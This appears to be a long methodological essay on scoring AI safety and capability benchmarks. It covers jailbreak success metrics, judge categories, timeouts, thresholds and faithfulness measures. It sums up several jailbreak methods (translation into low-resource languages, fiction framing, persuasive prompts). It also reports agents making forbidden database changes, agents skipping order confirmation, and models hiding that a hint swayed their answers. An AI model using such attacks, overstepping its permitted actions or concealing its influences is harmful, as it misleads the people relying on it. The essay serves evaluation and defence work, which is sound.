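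In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues compared keyword matching with two other scorers. They tried eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B), using the same 50 harmful requests each time, so each attack has 150 cases. The first scorer was a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of answers. The second was a language model, Qwen3-30B, which followed the instructions of an earlier scoring method, StrongREJECT, to judge whether each answer refused and how specific and convincing it was.

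| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception (the request becomes a science-fiction story) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

The low-resource-language attack translates the request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, languages with little training data, and translates the answers back into English. It was the most successful of the eight attacks by keyword matching and the least successful according to the judge. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's answers, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Vicuna seems to have treated the prompt as a translation task. One request asked for a letter with false accusations against an employee, and the answer was a single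 garbled sentence about such a letter, with no refusal phrase for keyword matching to detect.

The 96.0% is almost certainly far too high, but the 2.7% may be wrong too. Nobody has compared this judge's verdicts with careful human labels, and the tests of the original StrongREJECT scorer used a different model. The Qwen model also wrote the persuasive prompts that it later judged, and it counted all 50 of them as successful against Vicuna, where the classifier counted nine. The best evidence in the judge's favor comes from a separate experiment with repeated answers to undisguised requests. One author's informal reading put the success rate there at about 42%, compared with 50% from the judge and 100% from keyword matching.

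The judge also has too few categories. Its instructions require it to treat an answer with no relevant content as a refusal, and never to leave a score blank or write "N/A". A mistranslation therefore counts as a refusal, although the model didn't refuse anything. This is reasonable for measuring how often the attack produced useful harmful material. But the 2.7% doesn't show whether the model's safety training works in Zulu, because a model that didn't understand a request had no chance to refuse it.

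Keyword matching can still be useful for comparing models. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, scored 79 models with both a keyword check and a model judge, and the two sets of success rates correlated at 0.86. Vicuna was also the most vulnerable model by all three scorers in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. Comparing attacks is riskier, probably because each attack changes the form of the answers. A translation attack produces many answers that lack refusal phrases for reasons unrelated to compliance, which raises its measured success rate relative to other attacks.

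### Whether silence means danger or safety

Keyword matching makes models look more dangerous than they are, because it counts any answer without a recognised refusal phrase as a successful attack. A harm detector makes them look safer, because it passes the harmful answers it misses. Suppose a model gives 100 answers to disguised harmful requests, of which 50 are refusals and 20 are harmful. The keyword matcher recognises 45 of the refusals, and the harm detector finds 12 of the harmful answers. If neither flags anything else, the keyword matcher counts 55 successful attacks and the harm detector counts 12.

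| Type of answer | Number | Flagged by the refusal check | Flagged by the harm detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 50 | 45 | 0 |
| Neither a refusal nor any help | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful help | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| Reported attack success rate | | 55% | 12% |

The true rate is 20%. Neither scorer flags an answer wrongly, so all the errors are answers that should have been flagged but weren't. The 30 answers that neither refuse nor help cause more of the refusal check's error than the five refusals it missed, and a longer list of refusal phrases wouldn't catch them.

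If the refusal check stopped working, the scorer would count every attack as a success. A developer testing its own model would probably investigate that result, but someone presenting a new attack has less reason to.

Refusal checks can also miss successful attacks, because an answer can apologise and then comply. For the persuasive prompts on Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues' judge counted 50 successes and keyword matching counted 46. Either four answers with refusal phrases were harmful anyway, or the judge was wrong about them.

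### A gate that flagged none of 100 conversations

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a scorer that lacked the right categories and wasn't connected to the verdict. The agent they studied takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. It searches the menu, fills a cart and is supposed to place the order only after the customer explicitly confirms it. The simulated test conversations mostly had five to nine customer messages each.

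A language model judge rated each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalization, and could also note a suspected bug. A separate gate then determined whether the conversation passed. In one batch of 100 conversations, the gate flagged none, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects.

Part of the explanation is the judge's list of categories. Across all their batches, Zhang and colleagues identified 30 problems that kept recurring, and 15 of them fit none of the three categories:

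| Kind of problem | Recurring problems | Matching category |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of the cart and earlier messages | 8 | None |
| Knowledge and use of tools | 8 | Partly "intent" |
| Tone and style | 7 | "Brand voice" |
| Rules such as asking for confirmation | 3 | None |
| Recovering from a misunderstanding | 2 | None |
| Safety, such as allergies | 2 | None |

The judge often detected a problem, writing a bug note for 125 of 220 conversations. Going by keywords in the notes, 114 were about order confirmation or the contents of the cart, and the judge filed 113 of these under brand voice. In one scenario, a customer mentions a newly discovered dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. A careful agent would first check the cart for dairy products. The judge filed failures to do so under brand voice as well.

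Better categories alone wouldn't have changed the outcome, because the gate didn't use the judge's ratings or notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule that a program could check on a single message. All 125 conversations with notes passed. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent hadn't responded, so in practice it measured whether the agent was running.

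Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the missing categories and letting a bad rating fail a conversation. They haven't tested this, and judging by their own figures, it could cause many false flags. Two people independently labelled 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, which makes 16 different conversations (20%) in total. The judge wrote notes on 57% of the 220 conversations. If those resembled the 80, at least about two thirds of the notes were on conversations in which neither person would have found a defect. Some of those notes may be right, because each person missed defects that the other found.

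The study comes from one company, Lumivate, and covers one agent for one client. A single analyst established the 23 defects. The simulated conversations included an unusually large share of the situations that the gate handles worst, so it might miss fewer problems with real customers. Zhang and colleagues also credit the gate with catching two of nine recurring problems in another batch, which is hard to reconcile with a gate that ignores quality, unless those two caused crashes or broke a fixed rule. The gate's lack of connection to quality is easier to verify than any of these rates, since it follows from how the software works.

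### Crashes, timeouts and empty outputs

Sometimes there is no output to score, or the scorer never processes it. Whoever writes the scorer has to decide how to count these cases, and often does so without meaning to.

An empty answer contains no refusal phrase, so simple keyword matching counts it as a successful attack. Helm and colleagues prevent this by requiring an answer to have at least ten characters to count as a success. They count empty answers and requests blocked by the model's provider as refusals. Blocking counts as protection if the test covers the whole service, but it provides no evidence about whether the model itself would have refused.

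Time limits and outages cause similar problems. Zhu and colleagues point out that SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, has fixed time limits in its tests, so working code can fail on a slow computer. WebArena can cut off an agent for sending too many requests to one of its websites. Because it doesn't handle the interruption properly, the agent appears to have failed a task it couldn't have finished. Zhu and colleagues recommend that a benchmark detect such interruptions and stop the evaluation.

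Missing scores can also produce a misleading pattern. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes an attempt to train controllers, small programs that choose an agent's next move, on τ²-bench. To find out which move was best, the researchers copied a conversation at some point, forced one move and let the copy continue for a fixed number of turns. The controllers then made the same choice in all 6,771 decisions, as if they had learned nothing. But τ²-bench scores a conversation only if the agent or the customer ends it, and most of the copies ran out of turns first. The exception was handing the customer over to a person, because that move ends the conversation. The researchers concluded that the pattern came from cutting the conversations short and was not evidence about the controllers.

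The more outputs are missing, the more their treatment affects the result. Suppose a safety test sends 200 requests. The model gives 18 harmful answers and 150 harmless ones, and 32 requests time out. Counting the timeouts as safe gives a harmful rate of 9.0%, and leaving them out gives 10.7%. If all 32 would have been harmful, the rate would be 25%. Leaving them out is accurate only if timeouts are unrelated to harm, which is doubtful here because detailed instructions take longer to write than a refusal.

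### Requiring evidence and adding a third verdict

The most direct fix is to record a pass only when the scorer finds specific evidence for it. For the non-refundable ticket, the criterion could require that the agent looked up the booking, told the customer the ticket doesn't allow the change, and left the database unchanged. For a jailbreak test, an attack should count as successful only if the answer contains some of the harmful help requested.

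Such a requirement can cause false fails. An agent might already know the ticket type from the conversation and correctly decline without looking it up, so the criterion should accept any sound basis for the refusal. The scorer must also receive the evidence that the criterion requires. Im tested safeguards that checked the evidence before an agent changed the database. In the cases Im traced, the summary given to the safeguards left out the order's status and the fact that the customer had proved their identity, so the safeguards rejected valid requests.

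A harm detector has no equivalent evidence of success, since no single passage proves that the rest of an answer is harmless. The evaluator can at least record that the detector ran on the complete answer. Im's record format is a good model. It marks every safeguard as disabled, skipped, executed or not reached. A safeguard counts as executed only if the record refers to a specific piece of evidence, such as a tool call.

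Cases without enough evidence for a pass or a fail need a third verdict, "not scored". Inspect's separate treatment of scorer crashes, described earlier, is a version of this. A workable rule is that the system under test is responsible for its own failures, while faults in the evaluation lead to "not scored". For the non-refundable ticket, the verdicts would be:

| What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|
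| The agent found the rule and declined, and the database is unchanged | Pass |
| The agent said nothing, and the database is unchanged | Fail |
| The agent cancelled the booking | Fail |
| The agent used up a time limit stated in the task | Fail |
| The simulated customer's software crashed | Not scored |
| The scorer crashed or returned an unreadable verdict | Not scored |

Evaluators should repeat unscored runs where they can and report how many remain unscored for each system. Many unscored runs can hide a poor result, particularly if a system's own outputs crash the scorer. In the safety test with 32 timeouts, the evaluator could report 18 harmful answers among 168 scored ones, 32 unscored runs, and a possible harmful-answer rate of 9% to 25% across all 200 runs.

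### Testing the scorer before release

A do-nothing agent takes a few minutes to write, and it should score zero on any benchmark of ability. If it doesn't, the tasks it passed are the ones to check. Zhu and colleagues' checklist asks benchmark authors to publish a trivial agent's result. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, got credit for this, because its paper reported the results of a search engine. If some default passes are unavoidable, the do-nothing score belongs next to the real ones, so that readers can see that scores start at 38%.

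Other trivial agents reveal different faults. One that copies everything it can see into its answer reveals loose text matching, as on τ-bench. For a jailbreak test, the evaluator can use a fake model that answers every request with the same sentence about the weather. Keyword matching would report a 100% attack success rate. A harm detector would correctly report no harmful answers, so even a useless model can get a perfect safety score. Zhu and colleagues also recommend a program that solves every task correctly, which would reveal whether a benchmark rejects correct solutions.

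Planted violations test whether the absence of a flag is evidence that no violation occurred. The evaluator edits an ordinary transcript to include a violation, then runs it through the whole system, from the raw transcript to the published pass rate. For the ordering agent, this could be a conversation in which the agent places an order without confirmation. The judge might well have noted the violation, but the conversation would still have passed, showing that the judge's notes weren't connected to the pass result. Testing the judge alone wouldn't have revealed this.

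A test of the scorer should include at least one planted violation for every category of event, with some visible only in a tool call or only by comparing two distant messages. It also helps to shut down the detector and check that the result is "not scored" instead of "pass". A handful of examples is enough for these checks, because a missing category or connection causes a failure every time. Measuring how often the detector misses real events takes many more examples, and those should be natural, since invented violations are often easier to spot.

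A detector can also be properly connected and still miss nearly everything. Im had two people label 120 conversations from τ²-bench, and they confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database. A model judge that could read the messages and tool calls passed all 11, even when its instructions included the airline's or shop's rules. The strongest model that Im tried as a judge passed six without the rules. With them, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct conversations. The planted violations therefore need to be mixed with clean transcripts, or a judge that fails nearly everything will look like a good detector.

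## Choosing the threshold of a detector

Most detectors first give each output a score, such as a probability of harm between 0 and 1, and then use a threshold to turn that score into a verdict. At a threshold of 0.7, the detector flags every output that scores 0.7 or more and passes the rest. Whoever runs the detector can therefore usually choose a point between flagging too much, as Im's strongest judge did, and flagging nothing.

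Lowering the threshold adds flags. Some of them land on real events that the detector had missed, and the others are false. Raising it does the reverse. Here is what an invented detector might do with 1,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful:

| Threshold | Harmful answers flagged (of 100) | Harmless answers flagged (of 900) | Reported harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 9 | 4.9% |
| 0.7 | 70 | 45 | 11.5% |
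| 0.5 | 85 | 135 | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 95 | 360 | 45.5% |

Every row has the same model, answers, detector and true rate of 10%, but the highest reported rate is nine times the lowest.

### The curve and the area under it

The usual way to show this trade-off is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which has one point for each threshold. A point's height is the sensitivity, and its horizontal position is the share of harmless outputs that the detector flags (1 − specificity). The curve runs from the bottom left corner, where the detector flags nothing, to the top right, where it flags everything. Random guessing gives a diagonal line, while a good detector's curve rises steeply towards the top left.

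Papers often summarise the curve by the area under it. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The invented detector has an area of about 0.91 if we join its points with straight lines.

A reader can't tell from that number which row of the table to expect, because the area depends only on the order of the scores. If the developer halved every score, the order and the area would stay the same, but the detector would flag nothing at a threshold of 0.7. The area also leaves out how common harmful answers are, which affects the reported rate. It also gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use. Nearly two thirds of the area in this example comes from the part of the curve where the detector flags more than 40% of harmless answers.

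The area is still useful for comparing detectors before anyone has chosen a threshold, and a paper can report it alongside results at one threshold. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), which tests language models that judge whether entries in two databases refer to the same thing, reports the area with precision and recall. But the precision and recall are for the threshold with the highest F1, apparently chosen on the same cases, so they are probably a little better than the judges would achieve on new cases.

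### What a middle score counts as

Many scorers use only a few levels, so choosing a threshold mostly means deciding whether the middle level counts as a pass. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a safety benchmark of 5,694 risky requests, uses three levels. A response scores 0 if it gives detailed help with the risky activity, even with a disclaimer. It scores 0.5 if it is ambiguous, or if it neither engages with the request nor refuses, and 1 if it refuses. A score of 1 is therefore the good result, which is easy to misread in a table. The benchmark's main metric is the share of responses that score 1, so 0.5 counts as a failure.

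Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, used the same requests with their own judge, based on GPT-4o-mini. One of the two authors then scored 200 responses from two small open models without seeing the judge's labels. Converted to the benchmark's scale, the results were:

| | Person: 0 | Person: 0.5 | Person: 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
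| Judge: 0 | 14 | 3 | 6 | 23 |
| Judge: 0.5 | 57 | 3 | 17 | 77 |
| Judge: 1 | 15 | 4 | 81 | 100 |
| Total | 86 | 10 | 104 | 200 |

If only a score of 1 counts as safe, 50% of the responses are safe by the judge's scores and 52% by the person's. If 0.5 also counts, the figures are 88.5% and 57%. This large gap arises because the judge gave a 0.5 to 77 responses that didn't properly back away from a harmful task, and the person gave 57 of those a 0.

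Under the strict rule, the judge detects 77 of 96 failures and wrongly flags 23 of 104 safe responses. Under the lenient rule, it wrongly flags only 9 of 114 safe responses but misses 72 of 86 failures. The strict rule is less accurate than its overall result suggests. The judge rates 50% of responses safe, close to the actual 52%, because its 19 missed failures nearly offset its 23 false flags, yet 42 of its 200 verdicts are wrong.

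The judge and the person don't have to use the same cut-off. Suppose only responses that the person would score 0 count as failures. Flagging everything the judge scores below 1 finds 71 of the 86 failures and gives a failure rate of 50%, against a true rate of 43%. Flagging only the judge's 0s gives a rate of 11.5%. The judge's cut-off can be adjusted without changing the pass criterion, and the right one is whichever best reproduces the person's verdicts. Changing the person's cut-off does change the criterion, and therefore what the benchmark measures.

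Evaluators also have to decide how to score incoherent responses. The table counts them as 0, but the person gave six of the ten a 1, presumably because gibberish doesn't help anyone do harm. Broadwater and Broadwater therefore don't count them as failures in their main analysis. That raises the judge's precision from 77.0% to 81.1% and lowers its sensitivity from 80.2% to 76.0%.

None of this shows that AIR-Bench's own scores are wrong. Its original judge was GPT-4o with separate instructions for each risk category, and Zeng and colleagues report a kappa of 0.86 with human labels (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). For Broadwater and Broadwater's judge, kappa was 0.60 on the two-way verdict and only 0.24 on the three levels.

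### A detector set to miss little

MLCommons is an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. Its *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then disguised by known jailbreaks. A multi-step language-model pipeline rates each response from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful behavior as acceptable, and again on whether it gives real help with it. For most categories of harm, the threshold for a violation is a 2 on either rating.

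Compared with human labels, this evaluator judged 16.4% of hazardous responses safe and flagged 37.9% of safe responses as hazardous. Maple and colleagues consider this the best balance among the candidates they tried. They tuned the evaluator to miss few hazardous responses, because those misses are the dangerous errors in a safety test, and accepted more false flags in return.

For a published rate, that is an expensive choice. If the same error rates held for another set of responses, the evaluator would report:

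| True unsafe rate | Reported unsafe rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.9% | 100% |
| 10% | 42.5% | 80% |
| 30% | 51.6% | 51% |
| 50% | 60.8% | 31% |

A system with 10% unsafe responses would appear to have about 42%, and a perfectly safe one would look only slightly better.

But the error rates evidently don't hold even for the benchmark's own responses. With a false-flag rate of 37.9%, any mixture of safe and unsafe responses would produce a reported rate of at least 37.9%. Yet the benchmark reports 11.08% for plain requests and 18.65% for disguised ones. Even the most effective category of attack, role-play and templates, averages 35.7%.

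The labelled responses must therefore differ from the ones in the benchmark. The 859 labelled responses came from 15 requests, 10 attacks and 12 systems, and may have included a larger share of borderline cases. Maple and colleagues point out that responses to disguised requests are harder to judge than those to plain ones, which could explain the 11.08% but not the 18.65%. Nine reviewers independently labelled the first 40 responses and agreed well on the final verdict (0.88), though less well on the two ratings behind it (0.54 and 0.63), but a single reviewer labelled the rest. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe rates as precise, and they grade systems by comparison with a fixed reference system.

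Broadwater and Broadwater's judge has the same inconsistency. In the 200 labelled responses, it wrongly flagged 17 of the 104 safe ones (16%), even with gibberish counted as safe. On the full set of requests, with five responses to each, it reported unsafe rates of only 7.5% for one model and 0.63% for the other. The labelled sample clearly contained a far larger share of the kind of responses the judge flags. A threshold that looks best on such a sample may be a poor choice for ordinary responses, and the error rates measured on it can't simply be applied to the published score.

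### Published cut-offs

Published cut-offs are hard to compare because the same number means different things on different scales. StrongREJECT scores refusals as 0. For other answers, it adds the ratings for convincingness and specificity (1 to 5 each), subtracts 2 and divides by 8. An answer rated 2 and 1 scores 0.125, and one rated 3 and 3 scores 0.5. Broadwater and Broadwater count any score above 0 as a failure in their main analysis and use 0.5 as a second threshold for more serious failures, so the answer scoring 0.125 is a failure only by the main threshold.

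JADES, another jailbreak scorer, breaks the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and adds up their scores. Its published cut-off for a successful attack is 0.25. When it uses three categories, 0.25 separates failure from partial success and 0.75 separates partial from full success, so the single cut-off of 0.25 counts partial successes as successful attacks.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six such scorers with human labels, using the published cut-off for scorers that returned a graded score. Mu counted partial success as success where the labels had three levels, which is consistent with JADES's 0.25 cut-off. Counting only full successes would require the 0.75 cut-off and would give a lower success rate for the same answers.

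One of Mu's two datasets has 330 answers without explicit refusals, of which people labelled 73 (22.1%) as successful attacks. Mu's percentages imply that JADES missed 6 of these and wrongly flagged 10 other answers. The judge from JailbreakBench, which gives a single yes-or-no verdict, missed 18 and wrongly flagged 30. The JailbreakBench judge made three times as many errors as JADES, yet the two would report similar success rates, 25.8% for JailbreakBench and 23.3% for JADES.

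The same team built JADES and the other dataset, so JADES's cut-off might suit that data unusually well, but JADES had the best results on both datasets. Mu ran five of the scorers with a judging model of Mu's choice and kept the published cut-offs. A different judging model can give higher or lower scores to the same answers, and Mu doesn't report other thresholds, so the comparison can't show how well each scorer would do at its best setting.

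### Proofs that pass at 0.9

The same problem arises for success checks, where a high score means a pass. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) consists of 272 university-level mathematics problems, each with proofs from five AI models. Human experts graded the proofs as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1, and 0.9 or above counted as a pass. A proof graded 0.9 may have small gaps in its explanation, while one graded 0.75 typically looks sound but has a subtle fatal error, such as confusing two kinds of convergence. The cut-off separates untidy proofs from wrong ones, which is a much better basis for a threshold than a round number.

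Seven language models then graded the proofs with the same cut-off. The experts passed 67.7%. Three of the models compare with them as follows:

| Judge | Pass rate | Bad proofs passed | Good proofs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2.5% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the other columns and the experts' pass rate.) DeepSeek-V3 comes closest to the experts' pass rate, partly because its false fails offset some of its false passes. But about 21% of its verdicts are wrong, compared with 18% for GPT-5.2 Pro.

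Raising the cut-off for a generous judge would lower its pass rate, but it probably wouldn't make the judge reliable. DeepSeek-V3's average score was as much as 0.20 above the experts' in some subjects, but 0.14 below theirs in complex analysis. A higher cut-off would offset the generous scores but make the results in complex analysis worse. Gonzalez and colleagues also asked the judges for a plain pass or fail instead of a grade, and the same leniency remained. A judge that answers only pass or fail still has a threshold, but it is inside the model and can't be adjusted directly.

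### Setting the threshold

The evaluator should begin by deciding how bad each error is. In the invented example, suppose that a missed harmful answer is as bad as 20 false flags, perhaps because a false flag only costs a reviewer a few minutes. The total cost, measured in false flags, is then 20 times the number of missed events plus the number of false flags:

| Threshold | Cost if 10% of answers are harmful | Cost if 1% are harmful |
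|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,209 | 130 |
| 0.7 | 645 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 435 | 179 |
| 0.3 | 460 | 406 |

The best of the four thresholds is 0.5 when 10% of the answers are harmful and 0.7 when 1% are, although the detector and the costs are the same in both cases. When harmful answers are rare, lowering the threshold catches few additional harmful answers but still flags many more harmless ones.

False flags distort results more when a single one can fail a whole task. Broadwater and Broadwater collected 150 responses to each request and counted the request as failed if the judge flagged any of them. Nguyen and colleagues give the chance of at least one false flag in K responses as 1 − (1 − f)^K, if the scorer wrongly flags a share f of responses and its errors are independent. With a false-flag rate of 1% and 150 responses, 78% of the requests that the model always handled safely would appear as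 failures. The evaluator should therefore choose the threshold by its effect on the unit that the benchmark reports, which here is the request.

The threshold that best balances missed cases against false alarms usually doesn't give an accurate rate. In the example, 10% of answers are harmful. A threshold of 0.5 is the best choice for deciding which answers a person should read, but it gives a rate of 22%. An evaluator who needs both results can keep that threshold for finding harmful answers and correct the rate separately.

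Next, to choose the threshold, the evaluator needs labelled outputs that are not part of the benchmark results. If the evaluator tries many thresholds and keeps the best one, its performance on those outputs is partly due to luck. With 20 harmful examples, an evaluator can always reach 100% sensitivity by putting the threshold just below the lowest-scoring one, but the next 20 may include one that scores even lower. The evaluator therefore needs another set of labelled outputs, not used to choose the threshold, to measure the error rates.

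Both sets should resemble the outputs that the detector will score, with similar systems, attacks and languages. They should also contain roughly the expected proportion of harmful answers, or the evaluator should adjust for the difference. Even then, the same threshold can produce different error rates for different systems. In an illustration from *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), two equally vulnerable systems get average attack success rates of 46% and 60% because the same judge makes different errors on each.

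The evaluator should write down the threshold, and how they will treat partial successes, ambiguous answers and gibberish, before seeing any results. Otherwise they can easily favor the threshold that gives the result they want, even without intending to. They should also record the version of the scoring model, since a new version may score the same outputs differently.

### Publishing results at several thresholds

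A threshold sweep recalculates the results at a range of cut-offs. If the scorer saved its graded scores, this takes no new model runs. Several benchmarks from 2026 publish sweeps for success checks, which show how much the headline number depends on the cut-off.

*EverydayBench* (2026) tests agents on everyday digital work. An agent passes a task if it earns at least 85% of the available points and no part of its work scores below 3. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a test of tool use, scores how much of the required content an answer covers. *CUDABeaver* (2026) tests models on repairing programs for graphics chips, and can require the repaired program to reach a certain speed relative to a reference.

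| Benchmark and system | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EverydayBench, all runs | 53.9% (at 75% of points) | 7.4% (at 95% of points) |
| MCP-Atlas, Muse Spark | 89.6% (at 0.50) | 82.2% (at 0.75) |
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.8% (at 0.50) | 40.2% (at 0.75) |
| CUDABeaver, GPT-5.4 | 55.5% (no speed requirement) | 15.5% (at 1.5) |
| CUDABeaver, MiniMax-M2.7 | 13.5% (no speed requirement) | 5.0% (at 1.5) |

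EverydayBench sets its cut-off at 85%, and 31.7% of runs pass. The pass rate would be 54% with a cut-off of 75% and 7% with a cut-off of 95%, but a reader can't tell this from the 31.7% alone.

One system's lead over another also depends on the threshold, and a stricter threshold can widen or narrow it. It widens the gap between the two models on MCP-Atlas from 34 to 42 points, but narrows the gap between the two models on CUDABeaver from 42 to 10.5 points.

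Rankings are more stable. In EverydayBench, the order of the systems at any cut-off from 75% to 90% closely matches the order at 85%, with a rank correlation of at least 0.94 (1 means an identical order). At 95%, so few runs pass that a handful of tasks can change a system's position, and the correlation falls to 0.87. *Perception or Prejudice* (2026), which tests how well models that process images and text assess personality, tried 27 combinations of three thresholds. The top three systems changed only when the minimum score from the judge was set to at least 8 out of 10, which reduced the best system's rate to about 4.7%. So readers who only want to know which system is better can worry less about the threshold if it is moderate, but a very strict one can make the ranking noisy.

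MCP-Atlas describes its threshold as "a reporting decision rather than a scoring decision", because the graded scores exist either way. Changing the threshold therefore requires no rescoring, but the choice still determines the published pass rate. The best solution is to release the graded score of every output, as *Perception or Prejudice* plans to do, so that readers can apply their own thresholds. The MLCommons evaluator returns only a yes or no, so readers can't apply other thresholds to its final verdicts. Publishing its two ratings for each response would at least let readers check how the results change if a 1 counts as a violation.

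Every row of a threshold sweep uses the same scorer and has the same scoring errors, so the sweep doesn't show which threshold is right. If the scorer gives a wrong proof full marks, the proof passes at every threshold. For a detector, each row should therefore include the sensitivity and false-flag rate on labelled outputs next to the reported rate. Readers could then see, for example, that lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 catches 15 more of every 100 harmful answers but also flags 10 more of every 100 harmless ones.

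## Deciding which outputs and events are counted

A threshold determines whether a detector flags one output. To turn many flags into a rate, the evaluator also has to decide which outputs to consider, what counts as one event and what to divide by.

For example, an evaluator tests whether the customer-service agent gives forbidden refunds by writing 20 tasks and running each one five times. This produces 100 conversations, each with eight replies from the agent. Six of the tasks (30 conversations) involve a refund. The agent breaks the refund rules in 24 replies, spread over 12 conversations and five tasks.

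| What the evaluator reports | Result |
|---|---|
| Replies that break the rules | 24 of 800 (3%) |
| Conversations with at least one such reply | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| The same, among conversations about refunds | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Tasks with a violation in at least one of five runs | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| The same, among tasks about refunds | 5 of 6 (83%) |

All five figures are correct, and the scorer made no mistakes. Each follows a different event-selection rule. Such a rule has five parts, which for the 12% are:

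- **Eligible outputs:** every completed conversation.
- **Event:** a reply that gives a refund the rules forbid.
- **Unit:** one conversation, however many forbidden refunds it contains.
- **Repeated tries:** each of the five runs counts separately.
- **Denominator:** all eligible conversations.

### Efficiency and purity

Event selection is a standard step in particle physics. *Optimal event selection and categorization in high energy physics, Part 1* (Matchev and Shyamsundar, 2019) describes it as choosing a subset of particle collisions that contains more "signal" (the process the physicists are looking for) and less "background" (everything else). Physicists call sensitivity "efficiency" and precision "purity". Purity falls when signal events are rare.

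*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) tests whether harmful text in a prompt leads a model to give harmful answers on unrelated topics. On 320 answers that people had also labelled, the study's judge had a sensitivity (efficiency) of 85.1%, a specificity of 98.9% and a precision (purity) of 93.0%. If only 1% of answers were harmful, its efficiency would still be 85%, but its purity would fall to 44%.

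Efficiency can change too. A second audit covered 80 answers, some chosen because they were close to the threshold. A reviewer confirmed all 14 of the judge's flags but found 20 more harmful answers that the judge had missed, so in that sample purity was 100% and efficiency was 41%.

Physicists can measure both on simulated collisions, which are labelled by type. They can also discard real events to make a signal clearer. Suppose one group of collisions contains 50 signal events and 100 background events, and another contains 10 and 900. A common measure of how clearly a signal stands out is the number of signal events squared, divided by the number of background events. This is 25 for the first group alone but only 3.6 for the two together, so a physicist who wants to know whether the signal exists should drop the second group. An evaluator who wants to know how often something happens can't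 discard outputs so freely, because dropping a group of them changes the rate.

### Three ways to decide whether a model admitted using a hint

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning "faithful" if it acknowledges what influenced the answer. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gave 12 open-weight models 498 questions, with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The five kinds of hint included a professor's suggestion and a claim about what the model had answered before. Young kept the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer, then used three classifiers to determine whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

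| Classifier | Rule | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | The reasoning matches one of 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| Patterns, then three model judges | The reasoning matches a pattern, or a majority of three language models find an acknowledgment | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | The reasoning treats the hint as a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The second classifier accepts everything the first accepts, so its rate cannot be lower. The three judges added about 840 cases, about a third of the cases that matched no pattern. Sonnet classified the cases independently and disagreed with the second classifier on 2,768 of them, or 27%. Only the second classifier found an acknowledgment in 2,046 of these, and only Sonnet did in the other 722.

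The gaps are much larger for some models:

| Model | Patterns | Patterns and judges | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 37.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models for faithfulness under the second classifier but seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B ranks ninth under the second classifier and third under Sonnet. The rank correlation between the two rankings is 0.67. With only 12 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90, so the rankings could be nearly the same or almost unrelated.

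The kind of hint matters as well. When the hint was a suggestion from someone the model might want to please, the second classifier found an acknowledgment in 97.3% of cases and Sonnet in 53.9%. For hints about how a grader would mark the answer, the rates were 80.6% and 77.7%. That looks like close agreement, but the two classifiers disagreed on 543 of those 2,829 cases, and the disagreements mostly cancelled out. (Young also breaks down the text-pattern results by kind of hint, but those figures average about 82% instead of 74.4%, so they can't all be right. The breakdown by model does match.)

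The study counts only cases where the hint worked, which also affects what its acknowledgment rates mean. Qwen3.5-27B switched to the hinted answer 1,308 times and MiniMax-M2.5 only 554 times. Under Sonnet's classifications, their acknowledgment rates are fairly similar, at 68.3% and 73.1%, but Qwen followed a hint without acknowledging it about 415 times and MiniMax about 149 times. Someone worried about hidden influence would probably care more about those counts, which depend on both how easily a hint sways the model and whether the model then acknowledges it.

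### Classifier error or a different event

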